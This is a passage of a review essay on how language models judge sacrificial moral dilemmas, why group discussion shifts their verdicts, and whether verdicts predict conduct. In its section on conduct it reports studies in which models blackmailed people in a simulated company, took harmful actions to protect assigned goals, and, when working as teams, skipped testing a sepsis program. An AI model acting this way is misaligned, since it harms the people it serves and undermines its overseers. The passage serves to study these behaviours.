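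The large effect of the prompt on GPT-4o's verdicts in the switch case fits the idea that models construct answers as they go. Himmelreich says we cannot tell from the data whether this is right or whether the model has a hidden disposition that some prompts obscure. A model with stable views could also, without being inconsistent, give different answers to "Is it right to report?", "Do people report?" and "Do you report?", which *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) treats as separate questions. The utilitarian boost is compatible with both explanations, because the prompt for the private rating includes the discussion transcript, which could provide material for a new answer or give a model with stable values reasons to reconsider.

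The best evidence of what safety training does comes from comparing versions of the same model. Cheung and colleagues did this and found that Llama 3.1 favoured inaction only after chatbot training. Such comparisons are hard with commercial models. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) compares two agents, trained on different preferences, in self-driving car dilemmas. Models often refused to answer in early tests, and the paper warns that models like GPT-4o already carry the effects of safety training. Differences between the two agents therefore show what the extra training did, but the verdicts they share could come from the earlier training.

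Recall is the least tested of the four. Himmelreich's descriptive prompt leaves out the dilemma's name, but a model could easily recognise a runaway trolley and a footbridge without it. GPT-4o-mini rated innocent and guilty prisoners almost identically, which looks like a response to familiar wording. But models gave similar average ratings when Marraffini and colleagues replaced the Oxford scale's statements with new ones, so memory of the published items probably explains little of those ratings. The boost is also hard to explain by recall, because the published verdicts on a case are the same whether one copy of a model judges it or three.

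### Accepting a sacrifice and caring about everyone

Even a perfectly stable profile may not mean what its label suggests. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2015) reports four online studies with 190 to 283 Americans each. People who accepted sacrifices in personal dilemmas did not show more concern for the good of all.

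In the first study, people who accepted more sacrifices tended to have stronger psychopathic traits (a correlation of 0.29) and a more lenient view of business misconduct such as padding an expense account (0.25). In the second, people who accepted more sacrifices said they would give slightly less of an imagined $100 bonus to a charity for people in poor countries (−0.12). Controlling for psychopathic traits removed this link but did not reveal a positive one. The last two studies found essentially no relation between accepting sacrifices and views on helping distant strangers or protecting future generations, even when the stories stated that the impartial choice would do more good.

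Kahane and colleagues propose a simpler explanation of why people sacrifice one to save five. These people may just think that saving more lives is better, other things being equal. They can think this without believing that they should count strangers equally with their own family, or sacrifice 50 people to save 51. Kahane and colleagues also point out that rejecting one rule against harm is far from accepting a theory that rejects all such rules, just as rejecting a religious ban on pork doesn't make someone an atheist.

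Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018), in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*, replied partly by defending the word "utilitarian", which they apply to any judgement that favours the greater good, whatever the person's motives or philosophy. In their seven studies, philosophers who described themselves as utilitarians or consequentialists were especially likely to accept sacrifices. Among ordinary people, process dissociation linked antisocial traits to a weaker deontological inclination (D), not to a stronger utilitarian one (U). Conway and colleagues also found evidence that a wish to reduce harm leads people to accept sacrifices.

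Everett and Kahane (2020) accepted in *Switching Tracks?* that process dissociation can pick out a real concern for outcomes. But saving more lives is better under nearly every ethical theory, so this concern is not distinctively utilitarian. People with a higher U were also no more likely to think that the affluent should do more for people in poor countries.

The newest evidence supports a position between the two camps. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, had people judge arguments between fictional participants and grouped 787 of these respondents by the side they took. The 171 people in the utilitarian group consistently approved of sacrifices. Within this group, those with stronger psychopathic traits were less sensitive to consequences, which counts against an antisocial motive. Yet the group considered generous help for distant strangers permissible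 but not a duty. A separate group of 108 did consider it a duty, and they preferred to sacrifice themselves when a trolley case offered that option. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer conclude that accepting a sacrifice usually reflects a moral concern to reduce harm, but that this concern is limited in scope.

The findings about psychopathy do not transfer directly to language models. A questionnaire about selfishness assumes that the respondent has interests of its own, and a model's answers may only repeat how people talk about theirs. The logical point still applies, and Himmelreich lists it among the limits of the trolley experiments. A "yes" to the push shows that the model accepts this sacrifice, but not whether it would accept one death to prevent two or give a foreigner's life the same weight as a compatriot's.

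Researchers can check some of this within the dilemmas by changing who is harmed. Kahane notes that people's verdicts depend on whether the victims are compatriots or relatives, which an impartial judge would ignore. Most of the models that Bolzoni and Capraro questioned failed a similar test, accepting violence against a man more readily than against a woman. A higher rating after discussion is therefore evidence of greater acceptance of the act, but not necessarily of greater impartiality, on which the published figures conflict.

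### Whether the boost is an error

Keshmirian and colleagues regard the boost as a distortion and suggest countering it with adversarial or dissenting voices. They are most concerned about medicine and law. If groups of clinical models began to advise sacrificing individuals for the greater good, that advice would conflict with a physician's oath to do no harm, and the public might lose trust in experts and institutions.

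A defender of the boost could answer that the solo judgement is the mistaken one. Cheung and colleagues found that models endorse inaction more often than people do, so a model answering alone may be too reluctant to accept harm, and discussion may bring out reasons it had neglected. Some philosophers and psychologists have gone further and see the link between deliberation and utilitarian answers as a sign that those answers are more rational.

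However, the fact that a judgement came from deliberation is only weak evidence that it is right. Everett and Kahane argue that any counterintuitive judgement takes effort, whichever theory it agrees with, and they cite research that also links deliberation to selfish choices. Agents hardly need a discussion to work out that five is more than one. In the published exchange about the two children, the agents accumulated excuses and never developed the main objection, so the discussion does not seem to have corrected a bias.

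Each side needs a standard that does not assume its own moral theory. For medicine, that standard could be a professional or legal duty. Critics would then have to show that a group recommends breaking the duty in a realistic case where a single model respects it. Higher ratings for fictional acts, most of them probably still below the neutral point, are not evidence of this. The oath also does not cover a bystander at a switch, so by that standard the boost could be an error in a hospital without being one everywhere.

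Defenders of group discussion could argue that it makes judgments more consistent. Contradictions caused by a bias toward answering "yes" or "no" are mistakes under any moral theory, so a discussion that removed them would be an improvement. Keshmirian and colleagues did not test whether their discussions removed them.

A utilitarian can share the argument about trust, because losing faith in doctors is a bad consequence. Dilemmas usually exclude such effects by stating exactly who will live and who will die. A group of models might therefore accept a killing in a dilemma and reject it in a real hospital without contradicting itself.

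Both sides should also reject forbidden acts that do more harm than good. If discussion makes models more accepting of those acts, it makes their judgement worse by either standard. The CNI dilemmas include such acts, but the July 2025 results contain contradictory signs and labels, so it is unclear whether discussion has this effect.

An increase in impartiality could also cause problems, as Keshmirian and colleagues point out. Impartial judgements can be unwelcome to the people who have to live with them. For example, people tend to say that self-driving cars should minimise deaths, but are much less willing to buy one that doesn't put its passengers first.

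### From verdicts to conduct

Verdicts on stories would matter most if they predicted what models do, but recent papers suggest they may not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a simulated company in which models with access to email sometimes used blackmail, although they score well on ordinary tests of safety and judgement. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reports that models facing the same conflict chose harm more often when they could carry it out through a software tool than when they had to pick between two stated options. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes models that call an act wrong as observers and then perform it as agents, and attributes the difference between models to their later training.

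*TPvG* (Zhang, Yu and Liu, 2026) measured how much the test format affects models' choices when they can profit from harming someone. It used a text-only version of a laboratory experiment in which a person receives money and can spend it to reduce the electric shocks given to somebody else. In the simplest format, 11 models read about the situation and answered "What would you choose to do?" In the sequential formats, they decided trial by trial how much to spend. One of these also described how the victim's hand moved after each shock. The table gives the average amount the models kept.

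| Model | Single question | Repeated choices | Repeated choices, victim's reactions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 models | £0.36 | £7.28 | £4.86 |
| GPT-4o | £0.00 | £8.14 | £3.19 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | £0.00 | £10.00 | £1.38 |
| Llama3-8B | £0.00 | £13.23 | £12.40 |
| Qwen-Max | £0.00 | £0.00 | £0.00 |

Ten of the 11 models kept no money when asked once, but eight of those ten kept some when they chose repeatedly. Asking only once would have made almost all the models look equally unselfish.

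The change in wording may have contributed as well as the repetition. The model was first asked what it would do and then, in the repeated version, how much it would spend, which makes an intermediate amount a more natural answer. Llama3.1-8B, the only model to keep anything when asked once, kept £4.00 on average, with a standard deviation of £8.43. Ten runs would give these figures if two kept £20 and eight kept nothing, so its answers to the single question were apparently all or nothing. Asking for an amount only once would separate the two effects.

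Describing the victim's reactions reduced the average amount kept, but the reduction was significant for only four individual models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models respond to harm-related cues in the text. They compare this with people in the original experiment, who kept more as the situation became more real, although their introduction reports the opposite human result. Nobody received a shock or any money in the text version. The results show that a refusal to harm can depend on the format, but they have no bearing on sacrifices made to save others, because the task pits another person's pain against the model's own gain.

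A model's behavior can also change when several agents share a job, even if none of them changes its moral views. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. With 28 sepsis cases among 100 test patients, catching 95% means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide which goal to give up.

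Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, who each wrote one part of the program. The teams' programs caught fewer sepsis cases than programs written by single agents. The difference was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. The models ranked differently on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at three points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A team's behaviour was therefore hard to predict from a single agent's behaviour or from the team's behaviour on another task.

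Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. Team members were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the fault once they had noticed it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. They explained much less of the difference in the news task, where the link was consistent only for Opus 4.7. The behaviours were not randomly assigned, and the model that identified them in the transcripts was given the outcome of each run. It had to quote evidence, but it could still have flagged negligence more readily in the bad runs.

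The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one agent authorized to change any part of the program. Mutual review and group chat did not reliably help, although group chat partly closed the sepsis gap for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

This differs from the utilitarian boost because the programmers in the basic team could not message one another, so no exchange of arguments can have changed their judgement. A group could condemn a harm in discussion and still cause it because no member checks the result. Srinivasan and colleagues also take the single agent as the standard of good behaviour. That is sensible when a missed case means a death, but in a sacrificial dilemma it would mean assuming that any boost is an error.

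### What a model's advice does to people

A model that never acts can still have an effect through the people who consult it. Lyu and colleagues tested how long that effect lasts in their experiment with the duty-based and outcome-based chatbots. People first judged the dilemmas alone, then discussed them a week later. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, when people judged the dilemmas alone again, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

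Lyu and colleagues infer that people had internalised the arguments. But part of the lasting effect could be memory, because the follow-up used the same dilemmas that people had already discussed, in an average of about 49 exchanges each. New dilemmas would have been a stricter test of whether their general outlook had changed.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a comparison group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed, including compulsory vaccination, abortion rights and limits on gun ownership. The duty-based chatbot strengthened people's deontological inclination, and people with a stronger deontological inclination were less favourable to the policies. The researchers estimate that, by strengthening this inclination, the chatbot lowered people's intention to vote for all 11. The outcome-based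 chatbot made people more utilitarian, but this change had no significant effect on their policy views. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who care about outcomes can still disagree about what a policy's outcomes will be.

The estimates for the duty-based chatbot are of an indirect effect, which relies partly on a correlation between deontological inclinations and opposition to the policies. People with strong deontological inclinations may oppose these policies for reasons, such as religion, that no chatbot changed. All 11 policies were also new, so voting against them meant keeping things as they were. Because process dissociation counts a dislike of intervening as part of D, the chatbot may have made people more attached to moral rules or merely more reluctant to approve of change. Including proposals to repeal existing laws would help distinguish these two explanations.
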